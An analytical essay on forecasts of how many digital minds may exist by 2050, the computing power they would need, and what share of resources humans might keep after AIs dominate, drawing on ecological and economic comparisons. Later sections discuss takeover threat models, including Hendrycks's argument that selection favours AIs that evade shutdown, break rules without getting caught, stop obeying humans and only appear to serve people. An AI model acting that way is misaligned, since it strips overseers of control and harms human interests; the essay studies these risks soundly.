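As long as human customers decide what AIs do, forecasters can estimate the future uses of AI from what people are likely to want. Shiller, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses this method to estimate how many digital minds there will be in each year up to 2050, treating simulated people as one product among many. He makes a second estimate from the number of AI chips that companies may build. For this one he guesses the share of computation that will go to digital minds, so the estimate can't be used to predict that share.

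### Five observable traits

Shiller counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of the following traits:

- goals or desires that stay consistent over time and across situations
- a stable personality of its own
- the ability to get around in a physical or digital environment and deal with what it meets there
- the ability to learn and to change its beliefs or interests
- general intelligence, creativity or mental flexibility

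The list excludes consciousness because nobody knows how future systems will work inside or which theory of consciousness to apply to them, and because Shiller thinks public reactions will depend largely on appearances. A system only has to look as if it has goals, and it doesn't need all five traits. A program with stable goals, intelligence and autonomy would count even without access to the outside world. A chatbot that answers cleverly but has no stable goals, perception or personality would barely qualify.

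To compare systems, Shiller gives each trait 1 point if it is low, 2 if it is moderate and 3 if it is high. The total, *n*, lies between 5 and 15, and

mindedness = *n*² / 225

A system that is high on every trait scores 1, and one that is low on every trait scores 0.11. Shiller squares the total because he thinks the traits reinforce each other. For example, an intelligent system can have more agency than an unintelligent one. Squaring gives a system with 10 points about twice the score of one with 7.

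A robot pet gets 14 points and a score of 0.87, because it rates high on everything except intelligence. An AI researcher gets 9 points and a score of 0.36, because it can do its job without a personality or goals of its own. The score therefore measures how much a system seems like an individual, and is a poor measure of how well it thinks or how human it is.

### Adding up what customers buy

Shiller considers 17 possible uses of digital minds, from virtual friends to military drones. For nearly all of them, he models how customers adopt a new product. Each run of the model uses random values for the year in which a good enough product appears, the number of potential customers, the initial adoption rate, the yearly growth in adoption, the maximum adoption rate, the number of units per customer, and the fraction of products that count as minds. After many runs, he reports the median, the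 mean and an upper bound that only 2.5% of runs exceed.

He uses robot pets as his worked example. In most runs that include them, ownership starts at between 0.25% and 2% of potential customers and stops growing at 10% to 30%, with an average of 1.2 pets per owner. If there are 400 million potential customers, 1% of them buy a robot pet in the first year, and ownership grows by 50% a year until it reaches 20%, then eight years later there would be 80 million owners and 96 million robot pets.

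The example also assumes a 50% chance that no proper robot pet ever reaches the market. With that assumption, the median forecast should be close to zero, but Shiller's published median for 2050 is 104 million. His forecast seems to rest on more favourable assumptions than his example.

Adding up all the uses gives these totals:

| Year | Sum of medians | Sum of means | Sum of upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
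| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 63 billion |
| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 12.1 billion | 91 billion |

In the abstract, Shiller forecasts hundreds of millions of digital minds in 2050. In the executive summary, Shiller forecasts hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050. The table supports the summary for 2050, since even the medians add up to more than a billion. For 2030, only the means reach hundreds of millions.

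The first column is the sum of Shiller's medians, which is not the median of the total and may understate it. Suppose three products each have a 40% chance of selling a billion units and otherwise sell none. Each has a median of zero, so the medians add up to zero. But if the three chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one product succeeds, and the median of total sales is a billion. Shiller's sum of upper bounds is too high, because it assumes that every product does extremely well at once. Only the means can be added without this kind of error.

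### Assistants at the median, simulants in the mean

The most important uses differ greatly depending on whether they are ranked by median or mean. The table gives Shiller's 2050 figures for eight of them. Pretense partners are characters in games and role-play, and avatars stand in for people who have died. Simulants live in simulated worlds, where they pursue their own goals and form relationships with one another. The last column is the mean multiplied by the fraction of the time that each mind runs, with a mind that thinks at ten times human speed counted as ten.

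| Use | Median | Mean | Upper bound | Mindedness | Running time per mind | Running at once, from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 808 million | 1.4 billion | 6.1 billion | 0.54 | none given | |
| Virtual friends | 170 million | 1.1 billion | 8.2 billion | 0.87 | 6 hours a week | 40 million |
| Pretense partners | 119 million | 2.5 billion | 21.7 billion | 0.64 | none given | |
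| Robot pets | 104 million | 262 million | 1.5 billion | 0.87 | 3 hours a day | 33 million |
| Virtual researchers | 0.4 million | 862 million | 6.0 billion | 0.36 | 10 years of thought a year | 8.6 billion |
| Virtual employees | 0 | 1.3 billion | 9.9 billion | 0.36 | all the time | 1.3 billion |
| Simulants | 0 | 3.6 billion | 30.7 billion | 0.87 | all the time | 3.6 billion |
| Avatars | 0 | 0.3 million | 4.2 million | 0.75 | none given | |

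Shiller prints the same forecasts for virtual guides, such as tutors and therapists, as for virtual assistants. The totals for 2050 add up only if we count these figures once, so one set is probably a copying error. The table lists them under assistants, which Shiller elsewhere includes among the most numerous digital minds at the median.

Assistants make up 60% of the median total for 2050. Assistants and virtual friends need only software, and today's language models can already nearly fill both roles. Robots need better and cheaper hardware than exists today. Employees, researchers and simulants together make up 0.03% of the median total but 47% of the mean.

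The gap arises because these three uses are unlikely to involve many digital minds but could involve billions. For example, if a fifth of Shiller's runs had 18 billion simulants each and the rest had none, the median would be zero and the mean would be 3.6 billion.

Shiller's median forecast is zero virtual employees, but he thinks AIs may still do office work without being much like employees. A program that designs products could pass its work to one that writes code and another that runs tests, and nothing in the chain would have a lasting personality or goals. Employers may prefer this, since companies that sell AI workers have reasons not to make them look like slaves. Demand for AI friends is limited by people's time, while demand for research has no obvious limit, so the uses of AI that could grow most are also the ones least likely to need person-like AIs.

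To see which uses matter most for welfare, Shiller multiplies the number of minds by their hours of activity and their mindedness. Virtual friends and robot pets rank highest at the median, while researchers, employees and simulants rank highest in the mean. Based on the figures in the table, simulants and researchers have almost equal mean weights, each about seven times that of employees. The mean weight of virtual friends is only about 1% of that of simulants, mainly because virtual friends are active for only six hours a week.

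### Which of them would be simulated humans

Most of these products would not be simulated humans even if they had minds. A robot pet isn't meant to be human, and an assistant can be polite and reliable without having a human-type mind. Simulants come closest, since Shiller expects people to make them at least vaguely like humans. He cites the virtual town built by Park and colleagues as an early example.

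He also calls simulants highly speculative. They serve no obvious need, and many people might object to them. But nobody has to talk to simulants, so their number doesn't depend on humans' free time, and one researcher or game company could run millions. This is why simulants have the highest upper bound of any use, even though their median stays at zero in every year up to 2050.

Shiller's forecast includes human emulations only as one possible kind of avatar. He assumes that people leave avatars behind when they die, which limits the market to those near death. An avatar could be an upload of the dead person or a chatbot trained on their messages, which would be much easier to make. Even if every avatar were an upload, the mean forecast for 2050 would contain 344,000 uploads, or about three in every 100,000 digital minds. Shiller doesn't consider uploads who live and work for themselves,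 although he mentions Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy where such uploads do nearly all the work.

### From chips to minds

Shiller's second approach ignores what customers want. It uses three quantities:

number of minds running at once = total computing power × share for digital minds / computing power per mind

He describes five scenarios for AI chips to get the total. The last two columns of the table give the number of digital minds if they get 0.01% of it. One column assumes that each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's figure for a human brain. The other assumes 1.4 × 10¹², which Llama-2 7B, a small language model, needs to process 100 tokens per second.

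| Scenario for 2050 | Total operations per second | Minds at the cost of a brain | Minds at the cost of a small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips get no better or cheaper, and production stays at its 2025 level | 1.0 × 10²³ | 10,300 | 7.4 million |
| Computing power per dollar doubles twice and production triples | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 199,000 | 142 million |
| Computing power per dollar doubles four times and production grows tenfold ("moderate") | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 million | 2.3 billion |
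| Chips improve 64-fold and production grows 25-fold | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 40 million | 28 billion |
| Chips improve 512-fold and production grows 50-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 311 million | 222 billion |

Production here means the world's annual spending on chips, which reaches about $1 trillion in the moderate scenario and $5 trillion in the last one. Shiller calls these scenarios lower bounds because they leave out new kinds of hardware and any speed-up from AIs that design chips.

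These forecasts may already be too low for the near future. According to the Epoch AI figures used earlier, AI chips sold by the end of 2025 can perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second. If that capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach nearly 5 × 10²⁴ by the end of 2030, compared with about 10²⁴ in Shiller's most optimistic scenario for that year.

The share for digital minds is the weakest part of the calculation. Shiller considers shares from 0.001% to 10% and says that the ends of this range "aren't particularly principled". He thinks 10% might be right if copying the way human brains work is one of the best routes to general AI, and 0.001% might be right if digital minds are a niche product, perhaps a few overseers that manage large numbers of specialised tools. He finds 0.001% to 0.1% most plausible, and his main results use 0.01% and 0.1%.

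Shiller gives several reasons to expect a low share. Many chips may sit idle, for instance in drones that armies keep in warehouses. Research in mathematics or biochemistry could use almost any amount of computing power. Customers might also want much more computation for each request, and Shiller imagines using 10,000 times as much as today for a single picture or piece of relationship advice. These are reasonable arguments for a low share, but none of them supports 0.01% over 0.001% or 0.1%.

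Shiller illustrates the calculation with a round figure of 2 × 10²⁵ operations per second for 2050. If 0.1% of this, or 2 × 10²², goes to digital minds and each mind needs 10¹⁸, there would be 2 × 10⁴, or 20,000, minds. (Shiller writes "two thousand" here, but gives the correct power of ten.) The same computing power would run 20 million minds if each needed as much as a brain, or 14 billion if each needed as much as the small language model.

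Shiller's main results use the small language model. He argues that such models already show a surprising amount of intelligence and that better training and design could make them good enough to run a digital mind. He also tries a much larger model, Llama-3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). He estimates that it needs 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but his own formula, two operations per parameter for each token, gives 8 × 10¹³. Correcting this allows ten times as many minds at this size but doesn't affect the main results.

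### How much computation the forecast minds would need

Shiller's second approach gives 2.3 billion digital minds in 2050 in the moderate scenario, assuming they use 0.01% of computation. This is close to the 1.34 billion from the first approach, but the agreement means little because the result depends so heavily on the assumed share. A share of 0.001% would have given 232 million, and 10% 2.3 trillion. The two approaches also count different things, since the 2.3 billion minds would all be running at once, while most of the 1.34 billion would be switched off at any given moment.

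The two approaches are more useful combined, by calculating what share of the computing power estimated by the second would be needed to run the number of minds estimated by the first. The table does this for 2050 in the moderate scenario. Its first row assumes that every digital mind runs for six hours a week, as a virtual friend does.

| Minds | Running at once | Share of computation at the cost of a small language model | Share of computation at the cost of a brain |
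|---|---|---|---|
| All uses, sum of medians | 48 million | 0.0002% | 0.15% |
| Simulants, mean | 3.6 billion | 0.015% | 11% |
| Simulants, employees and researchers, means | 13.5 billion | 0.06% | 41% |

Shiller concludes that a shortage of computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds. The table supports this conclusion if each mind needs only as much computing power as a small language model. But if each needs as much as a brain, the minds in the last row would use so much of the world's AI computing power that their price would surely matter, although high demand would also lead companies to build more chips.

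For simulated humans, the computation a brain needs is probably the better guide, since nobody knows whether anything as small as Llama-2 7B could run a human-type mind. Simulants would then take 11% of computation in the mean forecast and none in the median forecast. The 11% comes entirely from a minority of runs in which people want enormous numbers of simulants. That figure also assumes that simulants have human-type minds, but Shiller requires only that they behave as if they had minds. Simulants that just behave this way could need as little as 0.015%.

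### What experts expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about computer systems that really have experiences. They recruited through academic networks, groups that study digital minds, AI research and policy organisations, and their own contacts, and also approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Four claimed no specific expertise. Only two worked in industry, even though most participants expected companies to create the majority of early digital minds.

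In the survey, a digital mind is any computer system that can have subjective experience. Caviola and Saad told participants to consider only systems with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, because opinions differ too much about the combined welfare capacity of huge numbers of much simpler minds. They also excluded digital minds created by other civilizations or by anyone who might be simulating our universe.

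| Digital minds exist by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |
| Ever | 73% |

The 73% is lower than the 90% for digital minds being possible at all because people may never make them. Participants mentioned that regulation or an earlier catastrophe could prevent it. Almost nine in ten thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, though Caviola and Saad suspect that this partly reflects confidence that general AI will arrive soon.

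The sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible, which may have raised these probabilities. But Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues got similar answers in a 2025 survey of a larger and more representative group of AI researchers. The median researcher and the median member of the American public both gave 2050 as the year by which AI with subjective experience is 50% likely to exist. This makes it less likely that selection bias explains the dates, although it is hard to say how much evidence anyone has about when such AI will exist.

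### From one digital mind to a billion humans' worth

Caviola and Saad also asked how many years after the first digital mind the total welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. According to the median estimates, it would match that of a billion humans within five years.

Growing from one human's worth of digital minds to a billion takes about 30 doublings, which would take five years at one doubling every two months. Software can multiply that fast, unlike any human population. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin argue that if companies have an incentive to make conscious AI and face no constraints, its population could grow very rapidly because copying the program is easy. They note that some prominent AI researchers already work on designs with features that certain theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace,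 in which specialised parts of a system share information through a common channel. If the first conscious system is a new version of a popular chatbot, the count could start well above one, since millions of people might start using it within days.

Digital minds would be easy to copy, but each running copy would need computing power. A billion minds that each used as much computation as a human brain would need 10²⁴ operations per second, 25 times the capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If each used only as much as a small language model, a billion would need 3.5% of that capacity. A trillion minds that each used as much as a brain would need about 30 times all the computing power in Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050.

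Fewer minds could reach the same total welfare capacity if they were super-beneficiaries, each with far more capacity than a human. But most participants doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human capacity would contribute much to the total in the first ten years, so their forecasts suggest very large numbers of minds.

For these answers, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median probability of any digital mind by that date was only 40%. If we treat the five-year median as an even chance, multiplying the two figures gives a probability of roughly 20% that digital minds match a billion humans by 2045. This is only a rough guide because it combines medians from two separate questions.

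The condition also makes the growth forecast a poor guide to the number of human emulations. Participants thought that brain simulations, which include human emulations, were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience. But they expected machine-learning systems to come first, and the growth question was conditional on this. Digital minds could therefore reach the welfare capacity of a billion humans without including any human emulations.

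### Apparent minds and minds with experience

Shiller's forecast and Caviola and Saad's survey could both be right and still give very different numbers for the same year. If there are 1.34 billion assistants, friends and other systems with Shiller's traits in 2050, and none of them is conscious, his median forecast would be exactly right, but there would be no digital minds in Caviola and Saad's sense. Their participants gave a 50% chance that there will be no such minds by 2050.

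Conversely, an AI that does research might have rich experiences but no stable personality, so Shiller would give it a low score. A robot pet might have experiences too, but the survey would leave it out if its welfare capacity were well below a human's. Shiller adds that a system could have strong desires without many experiences, and that philosophers disagree about whether such a system would have welfare. Most of the survey's participants doubted that it would.

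Asking AI systems whether they have experiences may not settle which ones do. Participants expected only a minority of AIs without experiences to claim persistently that they have them, and only a minority of AIs with experiences to deny it. But if 5% of 1.34 billion apparent minds made false claims, that would still be 67 million systems.

Participants also disagreed about what share of digital minds people will design for company. The median answer was 10%, but about a third of participants expected most digital minds to have a social role. In Shiller's median forecast for 2050, virtual friends, both kinds of pets and pretense partners make up 36% of the total. The two medians might differ because of different expectations about consumers, or because Shiller counts any AI that seems to have a mind and social AIs are especially good at seeming to have one.

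Even a reliable count of conscious AIs would not give their share of computation. Most participants thought that only a small part of digital minds' welfare would occur before companies release them. The leading AI developers now use half or more of their computing power for research and development. If the participants are right and developers keep dividing their computing power this way, half or more of it would go to work that contains little of the welfare.

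### After 2050, and without human customers

Shiller stops at 2050 because he considers even the 2040s very hard to predict. The survey gives probabilities that digital minds will exist by various dates up to 2100, but many of its other questions cover only the first ten years after the first digital mind appears. Neither source estimates how many digital minds there would be in a civilization that can turn planets into computers. If each mind needed as much computation as a human brain, even Shiller's upper bound of 91 billion minds would use less than one part in 10¹⁶ of a planetary-mass computer's computing power. Digital minds would use a large share of such a computer only if demand for them grew almost as fast as computing power.

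Human demand for digital minds might not grow very fast. Shiller's model multiplies the number of customers by the number of minds each uses, and he expects human needs for company and help to be easy to satisfy. Free agents, AIs that choose their own goals and might earn money for themselves, are his only category without a human customer or creator who wants something from them. He sees little reason for anyone to build them, and his mean forecast is that there will be 2 million in 2050.

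However, Shiller notes that free agents might reproduce, which his model doesn't allow for. If 2 million of them doubled every year, they would outnumber all other digital minds in his mean forecast within 13 years. Their wants would then matter more than those of human customers, but neither he nor the survey estimates how many human minds they would choose to run.

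## What the shares of other species suggest

The rise of humans is the nearest precedent for a world in which AIs decide how to use most resources. Humans were also once a new kind of agent, and they took over much of what other species lived on. The comparison is relevant to the share of resources living humans might get and to how many of them there might be, but barely relevant to their share of computation.

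The ecological argument starts with a new kind of agent that is better than the older kinds at getting and using resources. It uses them for its own purposes, which leaves less for everyone else. The older kinds keep only what the newcomer wants them to have, what it loses little by leaving them, and what it can't reach. Cattle have pasture because people want beef and milk. Gorillas have a few forests that people have decided not to clear. Bacteria deep below the seafloor keep the rock they live in because nobody can take it from them. If AIs come to relate to humans as humans relate to these species, humans would keep whatever they have for one of these three reasons.

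### A ten-thousandth of life, a quarter of plant growth

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the mass of everything alive. They counted carbon so that water in organisms would not affect the result. For plants, they combined national forest surveys with satellite measurements. For ocean microbes, they multiplied cell counts from different depths by the volume of water at each depth and the carbon in a typical cell. The total is about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which humans make up 0.06 billion, or 0.01%. Even if the total is off by a factor of 1.7, the uncertainty they give, the human share is between 0.006% and 0.02%.

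Biomass is a poor measure of how much a species matters. Humans contain about as much carbon as termites (0.05 billion tonnes) but, unlike termites, have halved the mass of the world's plants since civilization began.

*Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) uses a measure that captures more of this influence. Net primary production is the carbon that plants add each year by growing. The measure counts the share that humans take by harvesting crops and timber, grazing livestock and starting fires, plus the share they prevent by replacing natural vegetation with less productive fields or with buildings. Suppose a farmer replaces a forest that would grow 10 tonnes of carbon a year with a field that grows 7 tonnes, and harvests 5 of them. The 5 tonnes harvested and the 3 that no longer grow add up to 8 tonnes, so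 the farmer has appropriated 80% of the forest's production.

Krausmann and colleagues took harvests from statistics and used a computer model to estimate how much natural vegetation would grow without people. Humans appropriated 13% of that potential growth in 1910 and 25% in 2005. If past trends continue, the share will reach 27% to 29% by 2050, but growing large amounts of energy crops could raise it to 44%. These percentages apply only to land. Plants and algae in the sea grow about as much each year, so the share of all growth on Earth is roughly half as large.

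| Total | Share of humans alone | Share of humans and their livestock |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of all living things | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Mass of all animals | 3% | 8% |
| Mass of all mammals | 36% | about 95% |
| Potential plant growth on land | no separate figure | 25% |

Humans also appropriate far more plant growth than their bodies need. In 2005, they took or prevented plant growth equal to 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry plant matter is about half carbon and contains about 18 million joules per kilogram, so this growth corresponds to about 17,000 GW. That is about 26 times the 650 GW of food that the 6.5 billion people alive then needed.

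Measuring AIs' share by mass would be just as misleading. Data centres weigh almost nothing compared with forests, and still would if AIs ran the whole economy. What is left for humans will depend on how much energy and land AIs use or make unusable for others.

### Wild mammals and kept ones

The shift towards humans is easiest to measure in mammals. *The global biomass of wild mammals* puts the living weight of wild land mammals, including water, at about 20 million tonnes (95% confidence interval 13 to 38 million) and that of wild marine mammals at about 40 million. By the same measure, livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and humans 390 million. Scientific American's *All of humanity weighs six times as much as all wild mammals* adds that cattle alone weigh 420 million tonnes, and that dogs, at 21 million, weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

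Other ecologists dispute the figure for wild mammals. Santini and colleagues scaled up local population densities and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answer that this method implies unreasonably large populations, and that ten species account for about 85% of the mass. The dispute matters little here, because even if wild land mammals weigh 55 million tonnes, wild mammals are about 9% of all mammal mass instead of 5% or 6%.

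According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute, where several of the researchers work, estimates that the total mass of wild mammals has since fallen by about 70%. Over the same period, the mass of humans grew by about 700% and that of domesticated animals by 400%.

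Much of the loss happened earlier. Humans contributed to the extinction of about half of all large land mammal species between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals have about a seventh of the mass they had before those extinctions, but call their figures for that period a crude first step. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who cite the early figures mostly ignore how uncertain they are. If there were more large herbivores then than Bar-On and colleagues assume, wild mammals have lost even more of their mass.

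### Apes, cattle, horses and ants

To predict what happens to humans from these records, we have to choose which animals to compare them with, and great apes are the usual choice. Probably fewer than a million chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans live in the wild, or about one for every 10,000 people, and most populations are shrinking. They survive where people have found no better use for the forest or have agreed to protect it. Protection can work, as it has for mountain gorillas, whose number passed 1,000 in 2018 after decades of growth. If humans fared as great apes have, they would survive as a small population in places that AIs set aside, with no say in where the boundaries ran.

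About 17% of the world's land now has some form of legal protection, but governments tend to protect land that few people want to farm. The world's largest national park, in north-eastern Greenland, is mostly under ice. Livestock production, by contrast, occupies more than a quarter of the land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*.

Livestock are numerous because they are useful to humans. If AIs wanted something that only living humans could supply, there might be more humans than there are today. But a large population can have very little control over resources. Cattle together weigh more than people do, yet they own nothing, and their owners decide what they eat, when they breed and when they die.

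Horses were also useful until machines took over their work. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, trucks and cars had spread. Horses could pull as well as ever, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Krausmann and colleagues report that draft animals accounted for 15% to 20% of all agricultural land and biomass use in Austria before 1950. Once tractors replaced the animals, farmers could grow other crops on that land, and in some regions forest returned. The number of American horses later recovered to around 7 million, mostly because people enjoy riding them.

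Ants are the hopeful case for anyone who expects AIs to be indifferent to humans. People destroy nests when they build a road, but they don't try to exterminate ants and don't compete with them for most of their food. Nobody knows how much human activity has reduced ant numbers. Bar-On and colleagues list land arthropods among the groups with too few measurements. The table assumes no change for ants. It applies each group's change to the 8 billion people alive today. Wild land mammals replace great apes in the table because nobody counted apes before humans spread.

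| Comparison | Change under human dominance | Same change applied to 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | Mass fell to about a seventh | 1.1 billion |
| Domesticated animals since 1850 | Mass rose about fivefold | 40 billion |
| American horses and mules, 1920 to 1960 | Number fell by 88% | 1 billion |
| Ants | No known change | 8 billion |

These answers differ by a factor of 40 and are not forecasts. Which row applies depends on whether AIs would find humans useful, in the way or not worth noticing, and we can't determine that from the data. All four rows also come from the rise of a single species, so they are only one case of a more intelligent newcomer.

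Humans might also move from one row to another. AI developers still need people to build power stations, make chips and pay for the results, so humans are roughly in the position of American horses in 1900. If machines take over that work, humans could first decline as the horses did, then end up like apes or ants, depending on how much of the planet AIs want.

### The gorilla problem and natural selection

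The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the comparison with apes "the gorilla problem". According to a profile in the NZ Herald, he means that gorillas now have only as much of a future as humans allow them. The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) stresses that a small genetic difference put them in this position. Gorillas and humans still share almost 98% of their genes, but the human line developed much bigger brains while gorillas stayed as they were.

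The AI researcher Richard Ngo's "second species" argument says that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own that conflict with ours, so they will end up in control of humanity's future. The example of apes supports only the step from greater intelligence to control. It provides no evidence about what goals AIs will have, and those goals would determine how much humans kept.

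In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tries to predict AIs' goals from how they will compete. Natural selection works on any population in which members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different tasks, developers base new models on old ones, and buyers and rivals copy whatever works best.

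Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and will tend to earn more, so other companies adopt agents like them. Likewise, an AI that a company can't easily switch off will outlast one that it can. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends any harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same case more briefly, but it draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so it adds no independent support.

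Hendrycks considers whether the causes that lead animals to help each other would also lead AIs to help humans. Some animals help others that can return the favour, but humans may have little to offer AIs that are far more capable. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals also help relatives when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss, though Hendrycks states this condition the wrong way round. Humans are much more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups whose members cooperate may outcompete other groups, but a group of AIs would gain nothing by including humans who slowed it down. He concludes that AIs would behave like an invasive species and that humans would become a displaced, second-class species.

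How fast this happens depends on what it costs an AI to leave humans something. Suppose that AIs which leave humans a small fraction *x* of their resources start with 99% of everything, that AIs which leave humans nothing start with 1%, and that both kinds grow in proportion to what they use. In each generation, the second kind gains on the first by a factor of about 1 + *x*. They draw level after

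ln(99) / *x* ≈ 4.6 / *x* generations

If *x* is 1%, AIs that spare humans lose their lead in about 460 generations. Farmland for 8 billion people needs roughly 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so AIs confined to Earth that left only this much would lose their lead in about 5,000 generations. If AIs used the whole output of the Sun but let Earth keep its sunlight, *x* would be 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and this would take 10 billion generations. Selection against sparing humans would then be very weak. Even so, Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime, so this would not protect humans forever.

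Selection against obeying humans could be much stronger. Hendrycks supposes that AIs might think a million times faster than people. An AI that waited one second for a human's approval would then lose the equivalent of 11 days. His argument therefore gives a stronger reason to expect humans to lose control than to expect them to lose everything. The argument also requires many competing AIs. He thinks a single dominant AI is unlikely, but accepts that enough global coordination could prevent the competition that natural selection depends on.

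### Where AIs differ from a new species

Unlike gorillas, which had no part in designing humans, humans are designing AIs. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about their true objective. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off, because the fact that they want to is evidence that it was about to do something they don't want.

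Hendrycks doubts that good design by some developers would be enough, since others would build less careful AIs that outcompete theirs. Developers also have less control than the word "design" suggests, and would have even less if AIs built the next generation. But at present AIs spread mainly by pleasing human customers. This kind of selection turned wolves into dogs, and it can favour AIs that serve people, although Hendrycks warns that it also favours AIs that only appear to serve them.

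Unlike apes, horses or ants, humans can own property and make agreements, so a person who owns a field can rent it to whoever replaces them at work. Hendrycks would answer that stronger parties keep agreements only while they gain from them. He does mention some very unequal partnerships in nature, such as the one between corals and the algae inside them. The algae pass on as much as 90% of the organic material they make, and get shelter and nutrients in return. People could create a similar dependence by building AIs that can't function unless humans are doing well, but he expects selection to eventually favor AIs that escape this dependence.

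AIs also need different resources than humans do. People cleared gorillas' forests because they wanted the same land, and they ate many of the large mammals that died out. AIs don't eat, so they have no use for crops or pasture as such, and they could put solar panels in deserts where hardly anyone lives. Human history gives some support to the hope that a growing economy can draw on resources its neighbours don't use. Between 1910 and 2005 the world economy grew about 17-fold, but the human appropriation of plant growth only doubled, mainly because crop yields rose and people burned coal and oil instead of wood.

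However, competition with AIs could leave humans without enough sunlight or a habitable climate. Humans have left other species a breathable atmosphere because they need one themselves. Machines can work without oxygen, rain or mild temperatures, and oxygen and moisture corrode many of their parts. Shade or waste heat from machines could make farming fail everywhere at once, including on land that AIs had agreed to leave to humans.

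## What share humans would own in an AI-run economy

Humans legally own nearly everything that people trade. If governments and courts go on protecting property after AIs take over nearly all work, and no AI seizes control outright, humans could live on the income from what they own. Their share of the world's wealth would depend on what they owned at the start, how much they saved and how well the law protected them.

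### Wages and income from capital

Most people now live on wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital, meaning everything productive apart from labour, such as machines, buildings and land.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think the split of income between workers and owners has stayed stable because production takes both workers and equipment. In their example, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When owners buy more equipment, each new piece earns them less and each hour of work becomes more valuable. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they argue that this would stop once robots could use the hammers. Owners could then keep adding robots without running short of workers, and would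 eventually receive nearly all income.

Wages could still rise or fall in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes how they might fall if AI workers multiply much faster than the railways and other equipment they need, because each additional worker then adds less to output. For example, suppose output is proportional to *K*⁰·⁴ × *L*⁰·⁶, where *K* is the amount of equipment and *L* the number of workers. If AIs as productive as people multiply the workforce by 1,000 while equipment stays the same, output grows 63-fold, but the wage falls to 6% of its old level. If equipment also grows a thousandfold, the wage stays the same. In both cases humans become a thousandth of the workforce, so their pay drops from 60% of all income to 0.06%.

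In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first grow and then collapse before machines can do everything. Kulveit and colleagues also draw on Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2018 that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex work, while AI could compete with people in nearly all mental work. In a later paper that Trammell and Patel cite, Korinek and Stiglitz add that poor countries would stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have grown quickly by equipping underused workers with imported machines. Without that advantage, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

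Trammell has since considered an objection to the idea that labour's share must vanish. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* explains that some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that people want a human to provide them. If machines make everything else almost free, rich owners might spend most of their money on human musicians and priests, and labour's share could rise. Shulman doubts that such tastes would matter much. In his interview with Wiblin, he argues that if incomes are fairly equal, parents who insist on a human nanny must work about an hour for each hour of care they buy, while a robot would give better care for almost nothing. Wages for such work also depend on who has the money, since AIs that owned most of the world's wealth might not care whether a human provides a service.

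### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

Let *H* be the wealth that humans hold and *A* the wealth that AIs hold, with growth rates *g*ₕ and *g*ₐ. After *t* years,

*H*/*A* = (*H*/*A* at the start) × e^((*g*ₕ − *g*ₐ)*t*)

Only the gap between the growth rates affects the shares. In the table, humans start with 90% of all wealth. Their wealth then grows by 5% a year, while AIs' wealth grows by 10%.

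| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 50 | 42% | 12 times |
| 100 | 6% | 150 times |
| 200 | 0.04% | 22,000 times |

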